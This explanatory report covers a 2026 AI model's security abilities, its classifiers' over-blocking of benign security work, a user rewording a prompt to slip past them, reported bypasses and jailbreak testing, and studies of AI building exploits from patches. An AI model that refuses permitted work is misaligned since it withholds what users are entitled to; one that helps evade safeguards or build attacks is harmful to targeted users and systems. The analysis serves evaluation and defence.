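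These 12 contracts are a small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Thieves had already stolen from all 12, so the test doesn't show how often Mythos Preview would find a flaw in a contract picked at random.

### The flaw in Zcash's Orchard protocol

Eleven days before Fable 5 came out, a security engineer using Opus 4.8 found a flaw that could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins in the cryptocurrency Zcash. The flaw was in Orchard, the newest of Zcash's private pools, which hide who pays whom and how much. To spend from Orchard, a user supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a payment follows the rules without revealing its details. The rules are written as a circuit, a list of conditions that every valid proof must meet.

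*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) is an account of the discovery written for Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group. In April, Shielded Labs hired Taylor Hornby, an experienced security engineer who knew Zcash well, to look for flaws with the latest AI tools. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used it to examine the Orchard circuit, with prompts and software he had built for the purpose, and found the flaw the next day. With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it produced undetectable counterfeit coins.

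The circuit lacked one condition, so it accepted certain calculations with false inputs. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) traces the flaw to two lines of code present since Orchard's launch in May 2022. Someone who knew about the flaw could have spent the same coins repeatedly.

Hornby told Zcash's engineers the same day. According to BlockSec, they suspended Orchard payments on 2 June and restored them on 3 June with a corrected circuit. After the public announcement on 4 June, Zcash's coin lost more than 40% of its value.

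Orchard's privacy makes it impossible to prove from the cryptography alone whether anyone had used the flaw earlier. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, because skilled cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and few people could have found it. They did not ask users to rely on that judgement, and said they were exploring a new pool that would count coins as they left Orchard. An existing check stops more coins from leaving Orchard than entered it. But BlockSec pointed out that a thief could have withdrawn counterfeit coins slowly without reaching that limit, and honest users would find out only if they later tried to withdraw more than was left.

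This case is a problem for Egorov's argument, even though the flaw was in a cryptographic circuit instead of a smart contract. Specialists who could read the code audited it over four years without seeing what was missing, and earlier reviews with older AI models also missed the two lines.

Opus 4.8 belongs to the tier below Mythos, so the case does not show that finding such flaws takes a Mythos-class model. It also does not show what the model could have done alone. BlockSec concluded that neither the expert nor the AI was sufficient without the other. BlockSec sells expert audits and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Shielded Labs' account supports it, because Hornby chose the target and built the tools around the model.

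### Contracts with unpublished source code

Egorov also assumed that reviewers can read a contract. Some developers publish only a contract's bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs, and keep the readable source code private. These contracts are "unverified", meaning that nobody has matched published source code to the bytecode. Decompilers can turn bytecode into something closer to source code, but the result is harder to follow than the original source.

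The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that thieves stole at least $36.7 million from protocols with unverified contracts in six months, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* counts five affected protocols. Chainalysis linked the thefts to AI, arguing that language models can read decompiled code much faster than people and that attackers can use them to scan thousands of contracts and rank the most profitable.

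Thieves could plausibly work this way, but a loss total cannot show that these thieves did. Thieves were also robbing such contracts long before current models existed. In Huang and colleagues' collection, which goes back to 2020, 116 of the 541 contracts had no published source code. The $36.7 million in losses is therefore weak evidence that AI found the flaws, though it is good evidence that hiding the source code does not keep a contract safe.

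Huang, Ji and colleagues cite the security firm Halborn, which reported signs that an attacker had used a language model in the 2025 theft of more than $120 million from the trading protocol Balancer. The attacker exploited a flaw in which the code rounded in the wrong direction. Signs that the attacker used a model do not establish that the model discovered the flaw.

### Did Beosin test Fable 5 or its fallback?

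Beosin, a smart contract auditing company, tried Fable 5 on contract code and credited it with finding standard flaws but not attacks that span several protocols. This matches Peng and colleagues' results with earlier models. It also suits Beosin's business, because projects that believe AI can catch only routine mistakes have a reason to keep paying auditors to find the rest.

Opus 4.8 may well have given some or all of the answers in Beosin's test, because a request to find exploitable flaws in a contract is likely to trigger the fallback. If so, the result would be weak evidence of what a Mythos-class model can do across several protocols. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 contracts in Anthropic's test, which is a reason to suspect that Fable 5 would have done better without its filters.

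The fallback notice lets a tester record which model gave each answer. A fairer test would report results for the two models separately, or use Mythos 5.

Some warnings about Fable 5 showed the same confusion. ZippFeed's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raises DeFi vulnerability fears!* pointed out that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, had helped find the Zcash flaw, and argued that a Mythos-class model would be a step-change "even safety-routed". But users whose requests go to Opus 4.8 get only that model's abilities, which the public already had before Fable 5 came out. ZippFeed also described the switch as silent, which contradicts Anthropic's statement that users are notified.

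### Would thieves go after keys and suppliers instead?

Tests on contracts cannot settle this part of Egorov's argument. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that relied on stolen private keys or on deceiving people, because their agents could not attempt them. A model could succeed on every contract in such a test even if real thieves took most of their money by other means.

Egorov's forecast is more convincing than the reason he gave for it. Developers and administrators often keep keys on ordinary laptops and phones, and front ends run in ordinary browsers. Mythos Preview has its clearest lead on that kind of software. Thieves with a model like it would probably gain more by attacking a developer's laptop than a contract that other models can already search.

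## Why did auditors and researchers say they could not use the model for security?

In June 2026, Fable 5's safety classifiers passed most security questions to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus for those questions. Auditors and researchers complained within a day of the release, and they were largely right. Anthropic had meant to block some of the work they described, and it had knowingly set the classifiers to catch a good deal of harmless work too. It has since relaxed the classifiers, and developers can now use the public model to look for flaws in their own source code, but not to build an attack.

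### What the critics reported

Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected four complaints from people in crypto on 10 June. Joseph Delong, chief executive of Colossus Pay, wrote that Fable 5 refused to audit a smart contract or even look at his repository, the folder that holds a project's code. Banteg, a pseudonymous developer at the DeFi protocol Yearn, saw no use in a smart model if "100% of your queries go straight into a trash bin". Taylor Monahan, a crypto security expert, thought the release changed nothing for the average security worker. Zeng Jiajun, who founded a wallet recovery tool, said the model often blocked requests and was too sensitive even for developing an Ethereum app.

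Researchers outside crypto described blocks on tasks that had little to do with hacking. Valentina Palmiotti, whom SC Media identifies as head of X-Force Offensive Research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), published by TechCrunch, quoted her and Matt Suiche, a member of the technical staff at the AI security startup Tolmo. Suiche found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the fallback. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told CSO that his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks all went to Opus 4.8.

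In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera, co-founder of SECStrike.ai, said that everyday terms such as "CVE" (the label for a publicly catalogued flaw) and "impact analysis" often triggered the fallback in his company's tests. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who carries out authorised attacks to test clients' defences, used the older Opus 4.6, which has no cybersecurity classifier. He objected to paying double for a model that passed his questions to Opus 4.8.

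Suiche, the most forgiving of them, thought it "better to catch more people than not enough" at launch and expected Anthropic to relax the filters as it worked with security companies.

Few of these people published their prompts, and none gave a count, so their statements don't show how often the filters triggered. But people in several specialities reported the same problem within days, and Anthropic had warned that the filters would catch harmless requests.

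Delong described a refusal, while Protos described a switch to Opus 4.8. Both can be right, because developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get only a rejection unless they request the automatic switch, as Willison (2026) explained in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*. Willison, an independent programmer, spent about five and a half hours that day adding features to his own software. He mentioned no blocks in that work and had trouble finding a task the model couldn't do.

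### An audit that never mentioned security

The most detailed account of a blocked session is *Automated Audits for Qubes OS and Mirage Firewall*, on the forum of Qubes OS, an operating system that keeps a user's activities in separate compartments. A user describes trying to have Fable 5 review a small firewall written for Qubes. After an earlier attempt failed, the user wrote a new prompt that did not contain the word "security". In it, the user addressed the model as a software architect and asked it to find problems with stability, logic and memory handling.

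This worked at first. The model read the main files, searched the rest of the code and began writing its findings to a file. The safeguards flagged the session after it had saved seven findings. Because the prompt had not asked for a security check, the user doubted the findings' value and asked Opus for a second opinion.

In this session, the block came only after the model had read the code and started to write, which counts against Suiche's guess that the filters worked by keyword. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, describes a different method. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, a second AI model helps decide whether to block it. Such a system can respond to the work being done, however the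 user describes it.

The Qubes user seems to have had an innocent purpose. But a thief would also reword a request to get past the filters, and classifiers that allowed this prompt would not have stopped many thieves.

### How the classifiers sort requests

Anthropic explained its categories in July, after the model returned. It sorts security requests by how much they would help an attacker compared with a defender. "Dual use" means the same work can help either.

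| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit for an authorised test of a company's defences | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow, apart from mistakes |

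High-risk work is the hardest to judge because many security professionals do it every day. Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful cases differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't reliably determine either from a prompt.

Harmless requests can also fall within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and requests above 50 are usually harmful. Blocking only requests above 50 would miss attacks disguised well enough to score 35. Blocking everything above 20 would catch those attacks, but it would also block all the harmless requests in the margin between 20 and 50. Anthropic confirmed that it set the classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably harmless, and that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for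 any earlier model.

By Anthropic's categories, some of the blocks were mistakes and at least one was intended. Its list of benign uses includes secure coding, incident response, security news and questions about past flaws, so the classifiers were wrong to flag the work that Suiche, Lee, Khera and Palmiotti described. Krell's offensive work is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic meant to block. Zeng's case is less clear. Developing an app is benign, but wallet recovery tools often work by guessing a lost password, which resembles the password attacks on the high-risk list.

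Anthropic also lists subjects these classifiers do not cover, including "general financial or crypto crimes and wallet stealing" and scams that involve no malware. For example, malware that copies a recovery phrase from someone's computer would be prohibited use, but a message that tricks the owner into typing the phrase into a fake website would be outside the classifiers' scope.

Fable 5 may still refuse to help with the fake message. Separate classifiers block some of the subjects on this list, though Anthropic did not specify which, and the model is also trained to decline harmful requests. But the filters that frustrated auditors were not designed to stop many of the ways thieves take crypto.

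### Where does a smart contract audit fall?

Anthropic's four categories do not mention smart contracts, but the tasks involved in auditing them seem to fall into three of the four.

| Part of an audit | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error that the auditor has already found | Benign use |
| Looking for a common mistake that other models would also find | Low-risk dual use |
| Looking for a flaw that other models miss | High-risk dual use |
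| Writing a transaction that proves the flaw can drain the contract | High-risk dual use |

Anthropic's high-risk list also includes hunting for bug bounties and assessing the security of financial infrastructure. Its examples are payment systems, messaging between banks, settlement, and the engines that match trades on an exchange. A decentralised exchange does a similar job, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would count it as financial infrastructure.

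The second and third tasks in the table both begin with a request to check a contract for flaws. At that point, neither the auditor nor the classifier can tell whether the contract contains an easy flaw, a difficult one or none. A cautious classifier would therefore tend to block the request, which probably explains what happened to Delong.

Better classifiers would solve only part of this problem. A Mythos-class model would have helped auditors most with flaws that other models often miss, such as those involving several contracts, and Anthropic intended to withhold that help from the public.

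### Can "under 5%" and "100%" both be true?

Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions and Banteg's 100% can both be correct, because few users do security work. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Type of session | Number | Share flagged | Flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Everything else | 960 | 1% | about 10 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 4.6% | about 46 |

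The overall rate is 4.6%, but someone who does only security work encounters the fallback in nine sessions out of ten. If sessions are independent, about 35% of such users would have all of their first ten sessions flagged and could truthfully report a rate of 100%. Even if the classifiers flagged all 40 security sessions, the overall rate would be just below 5%.

The same average would imply a much lower rate of flagged security sessions if more of the users worked on security. If 100 of the 1,000 sessions concerned security and the classifiers still flagged 1% of the rest, they could flag at most 41% of the security sessions before the total reached 5%. Nobody can work out from Anthropic's average how often the filters stopped security professionals without knowing how many sessions concern security. The average also includes fallbacks for biology, chemistry and distillation, so security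 fallbacks make up only part of it.

Another difference is that Anthropic counted sessions, while Banteg was talking about individual queries. In Anthropic's count, a session with one flagged request has the same weight as a session with fifty.

The 5% that Khera called a false positive rate includes every session with a fallback, whether or not the classifier was right. Calculating a false positive rate would require checking which flagged requests were harmless. The security-testing firm CovertSwarm (2026) was more accurate in saying "that 5% is the job" for anyone in security work.

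### Why Anthropic accepted the mistakes

Anthropic's main defence was that strict filters let it release the model sooner. In its launch post, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users, but it preferred this to withholding the model's other abilities from everyone while it built more precise filters. That was a good trade for people who use Fable 5 to write business software or analyse documents.

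The company also argued that the safety margin makes bypasses less dangerous. Someone who fools the classifiers slightly gets answers only to the requests nearest the boundary, which are mostly harmless, and would have to defeat the classifiers far more thoroughly to get a working exploit.

Anthropic's launch tests offer some support for this. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests in single messages, some using 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. The single-message test also doesn't cover patient attackers, who would keep trying over several messages.

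Anthropic's third point was that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. The discovery of the Zcash flaw had shown that Opus 4.8 was useful for security work. But auditors could already use Opus 4.8 at half the price, so Monahan was right that Fable 5 changed little for them.

Opus 4.8 also has filters. In July, Anthropic described safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models that blocked high-risk work, such as exploiting a flaw, unless the user had special approval. Fable 5 and then Opus could therefore block an auditor who wanted a working exploit as proof.

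The filters became stricter before they improved. Anthropic said it knew that the classifier it added on 1 July would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### How can approved defenders get access?

In June, only members of Project Glasswing could use a Mythos-class model for security work without these filters. Anthropic planned a trusted access programme that would let other security organisations apply, but it had not yet opened.

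Security professionals could already apply to the Cyber Verification Program, under which Anthropic checks applicants and relaxes its filters for those it approves. The programme then covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so an approved auditor could get more help from Opus 4.8 but still could not use Fable 5 for the blocked work.

In August, Anthropic offered more limited access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers on its Enterprise plan can have the model scan a repository they own. They receive a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. They can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an attack. This suits a company that wants to check its own code but is less useful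 to an auditor who needs to ask follow-up questions or test a theory.

Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

The larger change came in October, when Anthropic added Mythos models to the Cyber Verification Program and divided the program into three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
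|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

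Independent bug bounty hunters on a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access. Applicants need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. These checks could deter the many DeFi developers who, like Banteg, work under pseudonyms.

Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems, so audit firms, which review other people's code, need separate permission to use their access for clients. Getting it takes about a week. In the simplest arrangement, a firm's staff run the model and its client sees only a finished report.

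A firm that wants to write exploits needs Red Team Access and must prove its standing, for example with a testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with offensive security certificates, publishes information about its services and can show recent client work. Most established smart contract auditors could probably meet the registration and publication conditions, but certificates designed for testing company networks may be less common among their reviewers.

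Approval does not end the mistakes either. Anthropic warns that users in every tier may still find some permitted work blocked.

### What do the filters allow in Fable 5.1 and 5.2?

Anthropic first addressed the complaint about audits in Opus 5, released in July. Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic let everyone use it to find flaws in source code. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, also allowed this. Both models still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, for which the user does not have the source code.

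Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often do not. This is true of a bank's private software but much less true of smart contracts, because a thief can give a contract's public code to Fable 5.1 as easily as an auditor can. The new rule therefore helps honest auditors, but it doesn't distinguish them from thieves when a contract's code is public.

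The rule may also prevent useful work on contracts whose developers published only bytecode. Anthropic did not mention blockchains, but bytecode is a kind of compiled program, so Fable 5.1 would probably refuse to search it for flaws. Someone who wanted to check such a contract before depositing money would then need another model.

The number of mistaken blocks also fell. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic also ran the classifiers on samples of real user traffic sorted by another AI model. It found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The company had kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

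A benchmark result shows how much that margin hurt performance on ordinary work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity filters, even though the tasks had nothing to do with security.

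Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early tests than with Fable 5.1. If this reduction and the September one both applied fully to the same person, someone who used to encounter 100 blocks would now encounter about 16. This is a rough estimate because the September figure applied to some users and the two measurements may not have covered the same kinds of work. Anthropic says the new filters are as hard to bypass as the old ones.

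Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system) and exploit writing, and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that need more can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme.

Auditors without that approval are now at a fairly small disadvantage in finding flaws. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. The restriction matters more when an auditor has to prove that a flaw is real. Smart contract auditors often do this by writing an attack and running it on a copy of the blockchain, which Fable 5.2 still treats as exploit development.

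## Did security professionals expect attackers or defenders to gain?

Most of the security professionals who commented on Fable 5 in June 2026 expected attackers to gain first. They mainly argued that an attacker with a Mythos-class model might exploit a newly published flaw within hours, while many organisations take weeks to install the fix. Test results and breach figures support that argument, but they don't show how many more attacks will succeed. In October, the maintainers of the programming language PHP released fixes for two old flaws that put much of the web at risk. Researchers using AI had worked out how to exploit them earlier that year. Attackers tried to exploit the flaws more than 200,000 times in a week, but investigators had confirmed only a few break-ins by the end of the month.

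### What the commentators argued

SecurityWeek published comments from ten people, including Khera's and Krell's complaints about blocked requests. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the data-security company Bonfy.AI, argued that no classifier closes the gap between the time it takes to patch a flaw and the time it takes to exploit one. He cited Anthropic's figures that developers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that the model had found, while Mythos Preview had built working exploits from a published flaw in under a day.

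Cohen's comparison is slightly inaccurate, because developers normally keep a flaw secret while they write the patch. An attacker who relies on published flaws starts when the patch comes out and has until users install it. Users usually take longer than two weeks to do so, which strengthens Cohen's argument.

Devin Maguire of Cycode, which sells software for managing flaws in code, thought security teams had always found it harder to work out which flaws an attacker could exploit in their own systems, and to fix those in time, than to find flaws. In Maguire's view, a better model gives them more flaws to sort through. Myke Lyons, head of security at the data company Cribl, complained that defenders wait for purchasing and compliance checks while "attackers only need an account". However, ordinary accounts in June were subject to Fable 5's filters.

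Others worried about who could afford or obtain the best models. Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security firm Huntress, said Fable 5's price would leave small organisations below a "security poverty line", facing automated attacks without the tools or staff to resist them. Noelle Murata, chief operating officer of Xcape, objected that Mythos 5 was open only to intelligence agencies and selected defenders of critical infrastructure. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, similarly said that the divide between "haves and have-nots" had just widened.

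Murata described the access too narrowly, since Project Glasswing's roughly 200 members included companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase. But most commercial security teams had no access until Anthropic opened other routes in August and October. Bernstein's point about price is weaker. He expected attackers to use AI to look for the same easy targets, such as badly configured systems and missing updates. A small business can fix those without Fable 5, though it needs someone with the time to do it.

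Etay Maor of Cato Networks called the safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thought they would stop an opportunist but not someone with time and money, because they sit on top of the model and leave its underlying ability in place. The bypass reported within three days of the release fits his description. Forrester expected security teams themselves to look for bypasses, and predicted that the first document they shared would list prompts for getting past the fallback. It also warned companies that only Anthropic controls the scope and sensitivity of the safeguard they would be relying on.

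Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which sells security training, saw "no downsides" in making Fable 5 public, because skilled criminals had already been using AI to find flaws for about a year and defenders needed the push more. But he also predicted a "huge spike" in flaws found and exploited over the next two to three years, after which he expected software to become more secure. He agreed with Cohen and Maguire about the near future but was more hopeful than they were about what would follow.

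Nearly all of the ten commentators work for companies that sell security products or services, and several recommended something close to what their employers sell. Forrester sells advice to the companies it was warning. These commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the comments alone are weak evidence of what would happen.

### How a fix can help an attacker

The argument about speed depends on the patch gap, the delay before users install a published fix. For ordinary software, it usually develops like this:

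1. Someone finds a flaw and tells the developers privately.
2. The developers write a fix. In an open-source project, they may add it to the public code some time before they release a new version.
3. They release the new version, often with a short notice about what was wrong.
4. Attackers compare the old and new versions. The differences show roughly where the flaw was, and the attackers try to build an exploit for it.
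5. Each organisation tests and installs the new version at its own pace. Until it does, attackers can use the flaw against it.

A zero-day is a flaw that the developers don't know about, and an N-day is one that has a public fix. Attackers have to search for a zero-day, but they can use the fix for an N-day to see where to look.

The fourth step used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry malware struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. In 2023, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear. The security firm Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit.

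Some recent attacks came much sooner. WordPress, the software behind many websites, released an emergency fix on 17 July 2026, and attackers were trying to exploit the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) by UT Austin RSOC, a University of Texas security team. Digital Today, citing Google's M-Trends 2026 report, described attacks on two programming tools within 10 and 20 hours of disclosure. Attackers may not have needed AI for these, because some flaws are easy to exploit once a fix reveals them.

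### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

On 8 June, the day before Fable 5's release, Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested how far the company's models could speed up the fourth step. The researchers gave the models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. Firefox's source code is public, but for Windows the models had to work from compiled programs. Xiao had also led the 2025 tests on smart contracts.

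The researchers switched the safeguards off and gave each model three tries per flaw. They first tested whether a model could trigger the flaw and crash the software, which proves that it has found the right place. They then asked for a full exploit. For Firefox, this meant breaking out of the restricted area where web code runs. For Windows, it meant going from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

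| Result | Firefox, 18 flaws | Windows, 21 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview triggered the flaw | 14 | 18 |
| Opus 4.8 triggered the flaw | 11 | 15 |
| Mythos Preview built a full exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 built a full exploit | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. When the researchers gave it 50 tries at triggering each Firefox flaw, it succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

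The Firefox result is the more worrying of the two because Firefox updates automatically, which makes it close to the best case for defenders. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before most users can install them, and the median wait for these patches was 19 days. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour. An attacker with the same model could have had a working attack 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected browser.

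The results also cast doubt on how organisations choose which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. A team that put off the low-rated patches would have left that flaw open.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that someone without special expertise could now exploit a whole month's patches "in a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars. Their numbers don't quite support this. Mythos Preview triggered all 18 Windows flaws within six hours for about $2,200, which roughly matches the claim, but triggering a flaw only crashed the computer and didn't give control of it. The eight full Windows exploits cost $15,700, and SecurityWeek reported that they took up to 18 hours. The eight for Firefox took about 12 hours. It would be more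 accurate to say that the model could exploit about four in ten patches within a day, for around $2,000 each on Windows.

The study did not test the claim about expertise either. The models worked without human help, but in an environment that security specialists had built. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and the Windows exploits would be useful only to someone who already had an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

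Even so, this is a large change from a month of expert work. It applied less directly to Fable 5, which the public received the next day, because that model's classifiers were meant to block exploit writing.

### How long do organisations take to patch?

Maguire backed his argument with Verizon's yearly report on data breaches at many organisations. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) confirms the first of his two figures, that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches. This put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years.

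Maguire also gave a median of 43 days to patch. *Security Stagflation*, by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, cites the same report for a rise from 32 days to 43 in the time organisations took to resolve a flaw completely. It calls this figure a mean, but Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* calls it a median, as Maguire does, and gives the same 11-day increase. If it is a median, half of the cases took longer than 43 days.

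These figures don't measure the effect of Mythos-class models, because the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Verizon stressed in its press release that AI was helping attackers exploit known flaws within hours. But CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* reported that Verizon's researchers attributed the rise more to organisations falling behind on patches, and expected new AI models to make the problem worse. Verizon sells security services, so its researchers' more modest explanation is more reliable than its press release.

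Together, the two sets of figures show why people like Cohen were worried. In the table, an organisation installs a fix 43 days after its release, and only the time attackers need to build an exploit changes.

| Time attackers need after the fix comes out | Days the organisation is exposed |
|---|---|
| 59 days, as with WannaCry | 0 |
| 30 days | 13 |
| 14 days, roughly as with Citrix Bleed | 29 |
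| 1 day | 42 |

When attackers speed up from 30 days to one, the organisation's exposure more than triples. Speeding up further, from one day to one hour, adds less than a day. The exposure then depends almost entirely on how long the organisation takes to install the fix. If it did so on day 10, it would be exposed for nine days. A smart contract that nobody can change can't be fixed, so it would stay exposed indefinitely.

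Forrester recommended cutting the delay even if that caused outages. It advised companies to install some patches without full testing, or to use virtual patching, which blocks known attacks before they reach the faulty software. It reasoned that compensating customers for an outage costs far less than years of lawsuits over stolen data. This advice is sensible for a shop's website or a bank's app. It is harder to follow for medical devices and factory controls, which Xiao and colleagues singled out as especially exposed because their owners can update them only at fixed times.

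Faster patching also needs staff, who were already short of time. The Center for Internet Security noted that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and that some bug-reporting programmes, including curl's, had closed because of the backlog. Forrester expected "patch fatigue" to turn into "triage fatigue", as teams tired of deciding which reports deserved attention.

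### How much of this was due to Mythos?

If other models could do the same work, keeping Mythos behind filters would protect defenders less, but defenders without access to it would also lose less. Two days after Fable 5's release, Epoch AI compared models on an index combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

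Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several tests were too easy for both models to show a difference. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also recorded "a step up", though in a field that was already improving quickly.

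It was harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. That increase could reflect bigger budgets as well as a better model. The organisations had far more money to spend on searching, including Anthropic's $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thought the practical gain was more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

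Fewer false alarms help defenders most, because defenders have to check every report. The gain in writing exploits is clearer, but it helps attackers more than defenders. A defender can use an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but still has to fix the flaw.

Bruce Schneier, who had criticised Project Glasswing the day before the release, doubted that the model mattered so much. In an essay of 19 June, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, he attributed much of its ability to the "harness", the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and breaks up its work. He cited a Prague company that had reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable results with a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness. He thought other developers' best models were at most a few months behind, and open models less than a year behind.

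Schneier thought Fable 5 differed from earlier models mainly in requiring less expertise to use. Experienced developers had been able to get similar results since the previous year by building a good harness, but with Fable 5, anyone who could describe a goal could get them. This would allow more people to carry out attacks without making the best attackers much more dangerous.

His argument is convincing for finding flaws. The Prague company is probably AISLE, which Epoch AI credits with the narrower result that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. In Xiao and colleagues' Windows test, Mythos Preview built eight full exploits and Opus 4.8, with the same tools, built none. But Opus 4.8 came close to a full exploit several times, so a better harness might have narrowed the gap.

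### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Four months later, defenders faced an unusually large patch gap. PHP runs on about 70% of websites, and *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) described two flaws in it that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Researchers had noticed a potential problem in 2024 but could not find a way to exploit it. In 2026, the security company Calif found a way with the help of OpenAI's models. This supports Schneier's point that the danger did not come from one company's model alone.

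Many people feared that attackers would break into huge numbers of websites, especially after details reportedly leaked before the fixes were ready. The security journalist Zack Whittaker admitted he had expected an initial wave of mass hacks.

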